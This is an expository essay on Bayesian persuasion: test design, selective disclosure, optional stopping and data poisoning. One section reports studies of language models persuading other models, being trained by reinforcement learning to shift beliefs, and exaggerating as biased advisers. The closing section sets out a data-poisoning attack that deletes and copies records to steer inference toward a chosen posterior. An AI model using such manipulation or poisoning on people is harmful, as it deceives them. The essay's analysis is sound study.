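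In their example, a firm presents projects to investors, who gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one. Half the projects are good, and the investors approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With unlimited communication, the firm endorses every good project and one bad project in seven, and gets 57 percent of its projects approved. This takes 0.69 bits of communication per project.

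Now suppose the firm has time for only one yes-or-no message for every two projects, or half a bit per project. If it discusses half of the projects and ignores the rest, it gets 29 percent of all projects approved. It does better if it pairs the projects and endorses a pair whenever both are good, and one time in six when only one is. Each project in an endorsed pair then has a 7/8 chance of being good, and the firm gets 33 percent approved. As the bundles get larger, the share approaches the limit of 51.9 percent.

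Noise can do even more damage. If the channel flips each yes-or-no message a quarter of the time, a single message about a single project can never make the investors more than 75 percent sure, so they approve nothing. But the channel still has a capacity of 0.19 bits, and a firm that encodes many projects together can get 29.8 percent of them approved.

The same channel would harm the prosecutor less, because the prosecutor's best test needs only 0.28 bits. With one noisy message per case, the prosecutor could still win convictions in 45 percent of cases, and could approach 55 percent by bundling many cases.

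A sender with a very narrow channel can barely change the beliefs of a receiver that understands the code. Le Treust and Tomala cite an inequality that implies 0.01 bits can move a yes-or-no belief by at most about 6 percentage points on average. Most of the theory still ignores limits on the channel, according to *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (2026), which extends the rate-limited problem from a single normally distributed quantity to several.

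### What commitment requires

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment, an assumption that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split into three parts in *Information Bargaining*. The sender chooses a scheme before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then follows it.

If the prosecutor could write anything in the report, they would always write "incriminating". Knowing this, the judge would ignore the report and convict nobody. Economists call this cheap talk: the sender already knows the state and can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't verify it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender never does better in cheap talk, or in any other communication game, than with full commitment. A prosecutor who can't fully commit therefore can't exceed the 60 percent conviction rate in their example.

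They argue that commitment is realistic in many settings. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its organizers registered it before enrolling patients. A school can fix a coarse grading policy in advance, and a software company can offer a limited free trial, whose result the customer sees directly. The outcome is the same if the sender can withhold results but not forge them, provided the receiver knows which test the sender ran.

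The prosecutor also has no reason to keep investigating after seeing the result. After an incriminating result, more evidence could only put the conviction at risk, and after an exonerating one, there is nothing left to find out. But the best test works only if the prosecutor is the only source of evidence. An incriminating result leaves the judge exactly at the threshold for conviction, so any later evidence of innocence, however weak, would lead to an acquittal.

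A sender may be able to commit to payments instead of a test. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) considers a sender that publicly commits to a lottery over payment schemes and privately sees which one is drawn. This sender can get exactly the payoff of the best persuasion scheme.

Lin and colleagues point out that the sender both knows more than the receiver and makes the first proposal, two advantages that earlier work did not separate. If the judge could move first and commit to convicting only when at least 90 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best response would be a test that incriminates only one in 21 innocent defendants. The judge would then convict 33 percent of defendants and give the right verdict in 97 percent of cases instead of 70 percent. But the judge would find this commitment hard to keep, because a judge who ends up 80 percent sure would rather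 convict.

### Receivers with different priors or faulty updating

The prosecutor's test is the best in theory but very fragile, because it works only if the prosecutor knows the judge's prior and how the judge updates. If the judge starts from 29 percent instead of 30, the incriminating result raises the judge's belief to only 48.8 percent, and the prosecutor loses every case.

de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, suggest that a cautious prosecutor should aim above the threshold. A test that takes the judge to 55 percent would lead to convictions in 54.5 percent of cases, and it would still work if the judge's prior were as low as 26 percent. The prosecutor gives up about five and a half points of conviction rate for this safety margin.

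With many kinds of systematic mistake in updating, the belief the receiver reaches depends only on the belief that Bayes' rule would have given. If the sender knows how the Bayesian belief maps to the receiver's actual belief, it can plot its payoff against the Bayesian belief and take the concave envelope as before. The same method works for a receiver that updates correctly but starts from a different prior.

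Applying this method to the prosecutor gives the figures below. The true rate of guilt is 30 percent throughout, the judge convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50 percent, and the prosecutor knows how the judge thinks. Every test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants out of 100, so only the number of innocent people convicted changes.

| Judge | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
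|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly from 30% | 60.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Updates correctly from 20% | 47.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Moves only half as far as Bayes' rule requires | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| Underweights the prior, using the square root of its odds | 75.8 | 45.8 | 54.2 |

Underweighting the prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, helps the prosecutor a great deal. Underreacting to evidence hurts the prosecutor and makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, because the prosecutor has to supply a better test to get any convictions. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect in a model of a firm selling to a consumer. A consumer with an unreasonable bias against the product can end up better off than a rational one, because the firm must save its recommendation for products that suit the consumer well. Too much underreaction removes the benefit to the judge, since a judge who moves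 less than about 29 percent of the way towards the correct belief will never convict anyone, whatever the test.

A sender can prefer a receiver who underreacts to evidence if the sender's payoff depends on the truth as well as on what the receiver does. If it depends only on what the receiver does, the sender always prefers a receiver who responds fully. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, Abe wants a manager to put him in charge of a new venture, but only if the venture is good. If the manager becomes more than 80 percent sure that it is good, a colleague gets the job, so Abe must keep the evidence weak. With a manager who underreacts by a tenth, Abe can reveal more without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for a large class of updating rules that includes Bayes' rule, no rule is better than another for every possible sender.

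Some mistakes, such as correlation neglect, fall outside this scheme because the receiver's belief also depends on how the sender packages the evidence.

### Language models as senders

To see whether language models can design evidence strategically, Lin and colleagues tested whether five of them could work out the solutions that game theory predicts. They wrote 87 settings about bargaining and persuasion, including a teacher grading students and a seller describing products, and ran each configuration 12 times. Theorists had already solved 62 of the settings. On these, the answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the theoretical solutions, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for the three chat models.

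The two reasoning models then played repeated persuasion games. When the same side always proposed in o3's games, that side took 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the sides took turns, the final proposer averaged 0.49. This fits the claim that much of the sender's advantage comes from proposing first. But the prompts told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment shows that they could solve the problem when asked, not that they would behave this way unprompted.

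*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how far models could move another model's opinion. Seven sender models argued for 475 claims taken from debate websites and earlier persuasion studies. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its opinion of each claim on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 raised the score by 0.23 points on average and GPT-4o by 0.06. Over three rounds, the gains were 1.27 and 0.62.

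Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it for shifting the receiver's beliefs. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. With Mistral-7B, a receiver not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67.

The paper presents these results as strategic persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense, but the match is loose because the senders wrote arguments and did not commit to a test. The gains also look too large. If the seven answers correspond to equal steps in belief, the concave envelope is always less than one point above the receiver's starting score, so no test could raise the average score of a correctly updating receiver by a full point. DeepSeek-R1 raised its receiver's average score by 1.27 points, so the receiver seems to have been persuadable in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow. Forty-five people who reviewed transcripts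 found the receiver's changes of opinion broadly reasonable in direction and size, but changes that each look reasonable can still add up to a predictable drift. The effect also depended heavily on the choice of receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to put the commitment into the message itself. Their senders described how honest they were. For example, a seller would tell a buyer to assume that the seller will lie 80 percent of the time if the car is bad. The buyer could then use this figure to work out how much to trust the seller's praise. Eight models acted as senders and five as receivers in 100 scenarios where the receiver would refuse without further information.

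When the researchers supplied the probabilities and payoffs, senders using this method succeeded 82 percent of the time if they showed their calculations and 77 percent if they used plain language, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary persuasion. When the senders had to work out the probabilities and payoffs themselves, they succeeded 82 percent of the time if they showed their calculations and 92 percent if they used plain language, compared with about 80 percent for ordinary persuasion.

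Commitment probably doesn't explain this advantage. Nothing held the seller to the stated 80 percent, so a strategic receiver should have given the statement little weight. When He and colleagues removed the sender's description of its honesty from messages written by DeepSeek-V3.1, the success rate fell only from 98 percent to 95. Without the calculation of the buyer's updated belief and expected payoff, it fell to 88. Some of the 25 volunteers who compared the messages said that the calculations looked convincing even though they hadn't checked them closely.

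*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the sender can commit to a policy, on the grounds that an AI adviser usually speaks after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to one that the user could verify. It uses a cheap-talk game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it, and the receiver then estimates the number. The receiver wants the estimate to be accurate, but the sender wants it to be too high by a fixed amount, called the bias.

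Honestly reporting exact figures is unstable in this game, because the sender would inflate them if the receiver believed them. Vague messages can be stable because they don't allow small exaggerations. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 is indifferent between them, since the receiver's estimates would be 0.13 and 0.63, both 0.25 away from the 0.38 that the sender wants. With a bias of 0.01, seven messages are possible.

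Across 39,569 calls to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the senders did nothing of the kind. They typically stated the true number plus their bias. They conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative stable arrangement, and telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. (These pooled figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.)

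This strategy achieves nothing against a receiver that knows the bias and can subtract it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues score the models against such a receiver and call the exaggeration transparent. But the same message is the best one to send to a naive receiver that believes the reported number, because it produces exactly the estimate the sender wants.

The stronger models could also use the vaguer strategy. When the prompt mentioned how many intervals the theory allows, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the condition, while the other models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have the strategic ability but don't use it unless someone asks.

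## Selecting true facts and choosing when to stop

A sender that designs a test commits to it before knowing the result. Many senders instead see the facts first and then choose which ones to pass on. Even if everything they say is true, a naive receiver can become almost certain of something false.

### Showing only the heads

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. The receiver is deciding whether the coin is fair or lands heads 75 percent of the time. Each head adds log₂(0.75/0.5), or about 0.585 bits, of evidence for the biased coin. Each tail adds log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit, of evidence for the fair coin. The sender shows the receiver only the 50 heads.

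| Receiver | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|
| Sees all 100 tosses | 50 − 29.2 = 20.8 bits for the fair coin |
| Sees the 50 heads and takes them at face value | 29.2 bits for the biased coin |
| Sees the 50 heads, knows the selection rule and the number of tosses | 20.8 bits for the fair coin |
| Sees the 50 heads, knows the selection rule but not the number of tosses | about 0.6 bits for the fair coin |

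If the naive receiver started at even odds, it now puts the odds that the coin is biased at more than 600 million to one. The full record would have put them at 1.8 million to one against. A receiver that knows the rule and the number of tosses can work out that the other 50 were tails, so the sender has hidden nothing from it.

The last row assumes that the receiver considers every number of tosses equally likely, up to some very large limit. Adding up the chance of exactly 50 heads over all those numbers gives 1/p, where p is the coin's chance of landing heads. That is 2 for the fair coin and 4/3 for the biased one, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The ratio would be the same for 500 heads, so a longer list of favorable facts gives this receiver no more evidence.

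*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on LessWrong, shows how the same report can support opposite conclusions. A coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and the receiver doesn't know which side. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the reporter had chosen those three tosses in advance, the probability that the coin favors heads rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability falls to 0.06.

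A commenter on *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr oops* argues that if someone tosses ten coins and shows only the heads, no amount of Bayesian reasoning will fix the problem. That is too strong when the receiver knows the selection rule and the number of tosses, but it is right about the usual case in science, where readers of published results don't know how many unpublished ones exist.

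Consulting more sources helps if they select facts differently, because the receiver can compare them, but not much if every source faces the same pressure to leave out the same facts. The LessWrong essay therefore recommends that people who can't report everything at least say what they leave out.

### The mail-order prophet

A swindler writes to 1,024 investors, telling half of them that a certain share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to the 512 investors who got the correct prediction, and again tells half that the share will rise and half that it will fall. After ten weeks of this, the swindler has sent 2,046 letters, and one investor has received ten correct predictions in a row.

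Each correct prediction is twice as probable from someone who can foresee the price as from someone who is guessing. The lucky investor therefore has 10 bits of evidence that the swindler can foresee the price, all of it misleading. The other 1,023 investors have each seen a wrong prediction, so they know the swindler can't.

Even if the lucky investor suspects the scheme, the evidence is just as strong. Any particular investor has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten correct letters from this swindler, so the likelihood ratio is still 1,024. The prior protects the investor. If swindlers outnumber prophets by a million to one, the odds after ten correct letters are still almost a thousand to one against a prophet.

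The calculation changes if the swindler shows the ten letters to a newcomer. The scheme always produces one perfect record, so a newcomer who suspects it should give that record a likelihood ratio of 1. The investor saw whatever letters came, but the swindler selected the newcomer's record because it was perfect.

### How hard it is to choose the facts

With coin tosses, the sender can easily see which facts to show, but real facts often interact. For example, a suspect's fingerprints on a knife are incriminating unless the jury also learns that the suspect is the cook. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) asks how much computation it takes to choose facts in general.

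In this model, each fact rules out some possible worlds, and the receiver's belief depends only on the worlds that remain. Given a list of facts, a claim E and a threshold p, the sender wants to know:

Is there a set of facts R for which P(E given R) ≥ p?

Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set of facts works, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the worst case, each extra fact may double the number of combinations the sender has to search.

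The published proof has a gap. The proof relies on the exact cover problem, which involves choosing sets so that every item is in exactly one of them. Its test for overlap only rules out items that are in all the chosen sets, when it should rule out items that are in two or more. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pass this test even though each item is in two of them.

The theorem is still true, because a related problem called set cover can replace exact cover in the proof. Set cover asks whether some K of the available sets together contain every item. Each item becomes a world where the claim is false, and each fact rules out the items in one set. Each fact also rules out one world where the claim is true, which lowers the belief. One more world where the claim is false can't be ruled out by any fact, so the belief never reaches certainty and losing worlds where the claim is true always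 lowers it. With suitable probabilities, the sender can reach the threshold exactly when K sets are enough.

Wojtowicz suggests that this difficulty explains why law, politics and other persuasive work employ so many skilled people. It may also explain why people accept arguments from others even when all the facts are public, since checking an argument is much easier than finding one. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easy. If the facts are independent under each hypothesis, their weights of evidence add, so the sender can reveal every fact with a positive weight.

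### Half-truths

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an attacker that can hide facts but can't invent them. There are n yes-or-no facts about the present, each with a known probability, and they determine the probabilities of future events. The attacker sees all the facts and hides up to k of them. A naive receiver sees the rest and predicts the future, using the known probability of each hidden fact.

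They prove that this can make the receiver almost completely wrong. In an example along the lines of their proof, a machine has 1,000 parts and fails if any part is faulty. Each part has a 0.69 percent chance of being faulty, so on average about seven are, and the chance of at least one fault is 99.9 percent. If seven parts are faulty, the attacker hides the reports on those seven. The receiver sees that 993 parts are sound and assumes that each of the other seven has the usual 0.69 percent chance of a fault. It concludes that the machine has only a 4.7 percent chance of failing, when failure is certain. A strategic receiver would consider why the seven reports were missing.

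Finding the best facts to hide can be extremely hard, however. Estornell and colleagues show this with a logical formula whose variables are the facts. All the facts are true, but the receiver considers each one very improbable, so the receiver assumes that any hidden fact is false. Hiding facts therefore amounts to setting variables to false, and the attacker succeeds only if the resulting combination makes the formula true. Finding such a combination is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result even within a polynomial factor of the best one.

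The problem gets easier if the facts combine in simpler ways:

- If each event depends only on how many of its relevant facts are true, as when people's votes depend on how many of their friends like a candidate, a fast method can guarantee at least 1/n of the best possible effect, provided that each extra true fact always pushes the probability in the same direction. Getting arbitrarily close to the best effect would mean doing the same for another hard problem, finding the most tightly connected group of a given size in a network.
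- If each fact adds a fixed amount to the probability of an event, the attacker can find the best choice quickly by ranking the facts and hiding the k with the largest effects.

These results give receivers little protection in practice. Estornell and colleagues also tried a simple method that repeatedly hides whichever fact it helps most to hide. It did very well on random networks, though it can fail badly on networks built to defeat it.

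A receiver that uses Bayes' rule could plausibly overlook an attacker. Estornell and colleagues point to trading programs that began using lists of other traders' orders as evidence. Many proved vulnerable to traders who placed misleading orders.

### Reading silence as bad news

A strategic receiver can treat missing facts as evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument for this in 1981. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less than others over its lifetime. A sensible buyer should wonder what the salesman didn't put on a chart.

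Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't fake a proof. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 5.5. Sellers with quality 6 or more would do better by proving it.
2. Silence would then mean a quality from 1 to 5, and the buyer would pay 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would now prove it too.
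3. Silence would then mean 1 to 3, and the buyer would pay 2, so sellers with quality 3 would speak up. The price of silence would drop to 1.5, and sellers with quality 2 would follow.

Only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to speak, so a buyer can infer the worst quality from silence. Economists call this unravelling. It requires proofs that nobody can fake and a buyer who assumes the worst when a seller is silent, but it doesn't require a law against withholding facts.

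Unravelling stops early if the buyer can't be sure that the seller has a proof to show. Suppose half of the sellers at every quality level have none. A silent seller may then simply have no proof, so the buyer pays 4.64 for a product whose seller says nothing. Sellers who could prove a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4 stay silent because showing their proof would get them a lower price.

Cost has a similar effect, because a seller whose product is only slightly better than the buyer would assume will not pay for an expensive proof. The buyer must also know what the seller wants the buyer to believe, since silence is hard to interpret when the seller might want to shift the belief in either direction.

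A limit on how much the sender can show also weakens the argument. Wojtowicz gives the example of an application that allows at most three letters of recommendation. Nobody can blame the applicant for leaving out a fourth, although the reader may assume it would have been worse than the first three.

### When weak evidence backfires

If a strategic receiver expects to see the sender's best evidence, weak evidence can be worse for the sender than none. A juror who hears a prosecutor call a single unconvincing witness may conclude that the prosecutor had nothing better. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

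*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested this explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more or less than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant can reveal one stick, and the judge knows which answer each one wants.

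The 723 participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. Then they played the judge, giving their belief on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favored the contestant who had shown the stick. The weakest evidence was a six-inch stick from the "longer" contestant or a four-inch stick from the "shorter" one.

Sixty-seven percent of participants had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Weak evidence backfired for this group, whose average answer was 34.7. The other 33 percent gave an average answer of 50.1, so the weak evidence had almost no effect on them.

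Even the suspicious participants reacted less than the logic allows. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. Before any stick is shown, the chance that the average is more than five inches is 47 percent. If the "longer" contestant then shows a six-inch stick, a naive judge should raise this to 54 percent, while a judge who is sure that it is the longest of the five should lower it to 3 percent. The answers best fit a model in which contestants usually show strong evidence but don't always pick the strongest.

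The experiment didn't assign people to expect one strategy or the other, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as attentiveness. Asking about the contestants' strategy first may also have made people more suspicious than usual.

Missing evidence also means little if the speaker wouldn't have known about it. Barnett and colleagues cite related research on faint praise. For example, a reference that mentions just the candidate's good handwriting is damning only if its writer knows the candidate's work well.

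### Withholding that prevents learning

*Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) shows that a strategic receiver may never learn the truth, even if the sender has to keep supplying genuine evidence forever. In the main model, the sender is a company that is either good or bad. In every period it privately sees two independent signals, each "good" or "bad", and must disclose exactly one of them. It can't alter a signal, and the receiver knows its strategy.

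Suppose each signal is right 60 percent of the time. A good company sees two good signals 36 percent of the time and at least one good signal 84 percent of the time, so it can make anywhere from 36 to 84 percent of its reports good. A bad company can make anywhere from 16 to 64 percent of its reports good. Both can produce good reports exactly half the time, and if they do, the receiver learns nothing from the reports.

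To reach one half, each type of company must use the periods in which it has one good signal and one bad signal. The good company discloses the bad signal in 71 percent of these periods, and the bad company discloses the good signal at the same rate. Every report is genuine, but the receiver cannot learn the company's type from them, however many it sees.

With signals that are right 80 percent of the time, this is impossible. A good company then has to show good signals at least 64 percent of the time, and a bad one can show them at most 36 percent of the time. The receiver only has to wait and count. The ranges overlap if

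(accuracy)² ≤ 1 − (accuracy)²

which means an accuracy of at most about 71 percent.

Unravelling doesn't help the receiver here, because a good company cannot disclose both signals. Since every company must disclose exactly one result, the receiver never sees a company disclose nothing, which would be suspicious, even though the requirement looks like a safeguard.

A naive receiver would do even worse. A bad company that shows a good signal whenever it has one produces good reports 64 percent of the time, while an honest good company that discloses one of its two signals at random would produce them only 60 percent of the time. The naive receiver would gain about 0.16 bits of evidence per period that the bad company is good, or about 16 bits after 100 periods.

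The company cannot raise a strategic receiver's average belief, but it can choose when learning stops. It starts by showing good signals whenever it has them. If the receiver's belief reaches the level needed for approval, both types of company switch to uninformative reports and the belief stays there. The belief may jump past that level, which wastes some of the company's influence, but a more elaborate strategy can make this waste arbitrarily small. For a receiver that starts at 30 percent and needs 50, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the long-run approval rate can get arbitrarily close to the prosecutor's 60 percent. The company can do this without commitment or a choice of test. The strategy works for most priors, but not for those just below the approval level.

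The company in this example knows its own type, but Bird and Frug also consider a bureaucrat who starts out knowing no more than the politician he reports to. The politician will enact a reform once she is 95 percent sure which reform is right, and the bureaucrat wants no reform. At first he can't help informing her, because he doesn't know which signals to hide. If signals are right 60 percent of the time, he can disclose one of his two signals at random in each of the first seven periods while he learns from both. Those seven signals can make the politician at most 94.5 percent sure, and by then the bureaucrat knows enough to make all his later reports uninformative, so she never enacts a reform.

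Their general theorem covers many other limits on reporting, including senders that can sometimes fabricate a result. It compares the long-run patterns of reports that the sender could produce in each possible state of the world. If no two states have a pattern in common, the receiver eventually learns the truth whatever the sender does. If the states have more than one pattern in common, a sender that knows the state can produce essentially any distribution of long-run beliefs that averages to the prior. Slightly better signals can therefore take a receiver from learning nothing to learning the truth.

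### Choosing when to stop

Another kind of sender shows the receiver every result and chooses only when to stop. Suppose a researcher keeps tossing a coin in full view and stops when the tally looks favorable. Does the receiver need to adjust for how the researcher decided to stop?

Choosing when to stop tossing a coin doesn't change the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses about it, provided the researcher bases that choice only on the results so far. The probability of ending with a particular sequence is the probability of those tosses multiplied by the probability that the researcher stops at that point, given those results. The stopping probability is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the ratio.

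The sender can still hope for a lucky run, but if the receiver sees everything, Bayes' rule limits the chance of ever reaching n bits of evidence for a false hypothesis against the true one to 2^−n, however long the sender continues.

To prove this, call the false hypothesis H and the true one T. List every sequence of results at which the evidence for H first reaches n bits. By the definition of weight of evidence, each sequence on the list satisfies

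P(sequence given T) ≤ 2^−n × P(sequence given H)

No sequence on the list is the beginning of another, so at most one can occur, and their probabilities under H add up to at most 1. Summing the inequality over the list shows that, if T is true, the probability that any of them occurs is at most 2^−n.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains it by comparing the likelihood ratio to the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the true hypothesis at fair odds. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) says the chance to "*ever* double our money in a sequence of fair bets" is at most 50/50.

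How close the real chance comes to the limit depends on how far the evidence overshoots the target, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). With the fair coin and the 75 percent rival, the toss that reaches 10 bits must be a head, which adds 0.585 bits. The final likelihood ratio is therefore between 1,024 and 1,536, and the sender's chance of success is between 1 in 1,536 and 1 in 1,024. The mail-order prophet's evidence rises one bit at a time, so the chance for each investor is exactly 1 in 1,024. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) mentions that a test designed for a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent might have an actual rate of only 3.2 percent. It also shows that a receiver that fixes the experiment's maximum length in advance can safely accept somewhat weaker evidence.

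Selecting which facts to show is much more powerful than choosing when to stop. A sender that shows only the heads exceeds 10 bits of evidence at the 18th head, which takes about 36 tosses of a fair coin on average. A sender that can secretly abandon a bad run and start again is also selecting, and it will eventually reach 10 bits, although it may need more than a thousand runs.

The limit also protects receivers better than an ordinary significance test does. A researcher who checks a conventional p-value after every result and keeps collecting data until it falls below 5 percent will eventually get a "significant" finding, even if there is no effect. Statisticians now use Ville's inequality to build tests that remain valid however often the researcher looks.

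### What stopping can achieve

A sender may need much less than 10 bits. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to raise the judge's belief in guilt from 30 percent to 50, which takes 1.22 bits. A test that does this can incriminate at most 2^−1.22, or 3/7, of innocent defendants, and the prosecutor's best test incriminates exactly that share.

Suppose evidence is free, unlimited and arrives in very small pieces, and the judge sees all of it. The prosecutor keeps investigating until either the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50 percent or innocence is practically certain. The belief eventually reaches 50 percent for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, so the prosecutor wins convictions against 60 percent of defendants without designing a special test.

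Brocas and Carrillo (2004), in *A Theory of Influence*, separate the value of stopping the search for facts from the value of withholding them. They use the unravelling argument to say that a sender with verifiable facts gains nothing from its private knowledge, because the receiver infers from its silence what it is withholding. But the sender can still gain by deciding whether to collect more facts. In Brocas and Carrillo (2005), a revised version of the paper, everything the sender learns becomes public at once, and the sender can influence the receiver just by choosing not to learn more.

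Receivers can respond to a sender who chooses when to stop. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) discusses a model by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani in which a company tests a product and stops as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve it. If listening took the regulator time or money, and the regulator could decide whenever it liked, it would decide without listening, because evidence that leaves it just at the threshold is worth nothing to it. If the company can't stop testing without abandoning the product, the regulator can force it to continue by waiting. The company then has to provide the amount of evidence that is best for the regulator.

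Competition among sources can also help. A University of Southern California news release describes a later paper in which Brocas and Carrillo consider several sources of information. Competing sources release more information and have less power, sometimes none, to influence others by remaining ignorant.

### Where the limit on stopping fails

The proof compares the false hypothesis with the exact truth, but receivers often ask broader questions. Suppose the receiver wants to know whether a coin lands heads more than half the time, and the true rate is very slightly less than half. A patient sender can wait until heads lead by enough to make the receiver 99 percent sure of the wrong answer. The sender's chance of success approaches certainty as the coin gets closer to fair. A receiver with a sensible prior accepts this risk because it considered a coin so close to fair improbable.

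Another exception can arise without countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, gives conditions under which no experiment can be certain to raise a receiver's belief, and shows how this guarantee can fail without that rule.

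For example, suppose someone has picked a whole number, and the receiver gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the number is how many tosses a fair coin took to land heads. Under the second, every whole number is equally likely, so each must have probability zero, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than one. Whatever the number is, the sender can make the receiver certain of the first hypothesis just by showing it the number. The proof of the limit fails at its last step because the probabilities of the individual numbers under the second hypothesis add up to zero, even though some number is certain to appear.

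The flat priors that statisticians often use for a quantity that could have any value cause a related problem. These priors are called improper because their total is infinite instead of one. If H is spread over such a prior, the probabilities under H no longer add up to at most 1, and the limit of 2^−n doesn't follow. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* reports that Wang and Ramdas extended Ville's inequality to this case in 2023, so a receiver with a flat prior can still protect itself but must use their modified limit.

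## Deleting, copying and altering data

A sender that shows only the favorable facts risks the receiver asking about the others. An attacker that edits the dataset before the receiver sees it avoids this risk, because the receiver thinks the record is complete. Security researchers call this data poisoning. It can work even if every remaining record is true, and it may take very few edits. In the case studies below, 20 changes among 16,560 records turned a negative estimate positive, and 7 deletions among 919 records reversed a decision.

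### A weight for every record

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe an attack as a list of weights, one for each record. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 adds a copy. A receiver that applies Bayes' rule to the edited dataset reaches what they call the weighted posterior:

log P_w(θ) = log P(θ) + Σ wᵢ × log P(xᵢ given θ) − log Z(w)

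Here θ is whatever the receiver wants to know, such as the effect of a loan on profits, and xᵢ is the i-th record. Z(w) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The simplest case has two hypotheses, such as whether the coin that landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses is fair or biased 75 percent towards heads. Deleting a tail removes 1 of the 20.8 bits of evidence for the fair coin, while copying a head offsets only 0.585 bits, so the attacker should delete tails. After 21 deletions, the record has 50 heads and 29 tails, which slightly favors the biased coin.

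### Steering towards a chosen posterior

Most statistical models have several unknown quantities, each with a continuous range of values, so the attacker can't just rank the records by how much they favor one hypothesis. In posterior attraction, Carreau and colleagues have the attacker choose a complete target posterior, A, and look for the weights that bring the receiver closest to it. They measure closeness by the KL divergence from the weighted posterior to the target. The attacker can make at most B changes, counting each deletion and each extra copy as one, and can include any record only a limited number of times. Both limits are meant to keep the attack from being noticed.

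Only two terms of this divergence depend on the weights:

log Z(w) − Σ wᵢ × [average of log P(xᵢ given θ) under A]

This objective is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Along any straight line in the space of weights, the second term changes at a constant rate and adds no curvature. The curvature of log Z(w) along that line is the variance, under the weighted posterior, of a weighted sum of the records' log-likelihoods. A variance is never negative, so the objective never curves downwards.

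The slope of the objective with respect to one record's weight is also simple:

slope for record i = [average of log P(xᵢ given θ) under P_w] − [average of log P(xᵢ given θ) under A]

If a record fits the receiver's current posterior better than it fits the target, its slope is positive, so the attacker should reduce its weight. If it fits the target better, the attacker should copy it.

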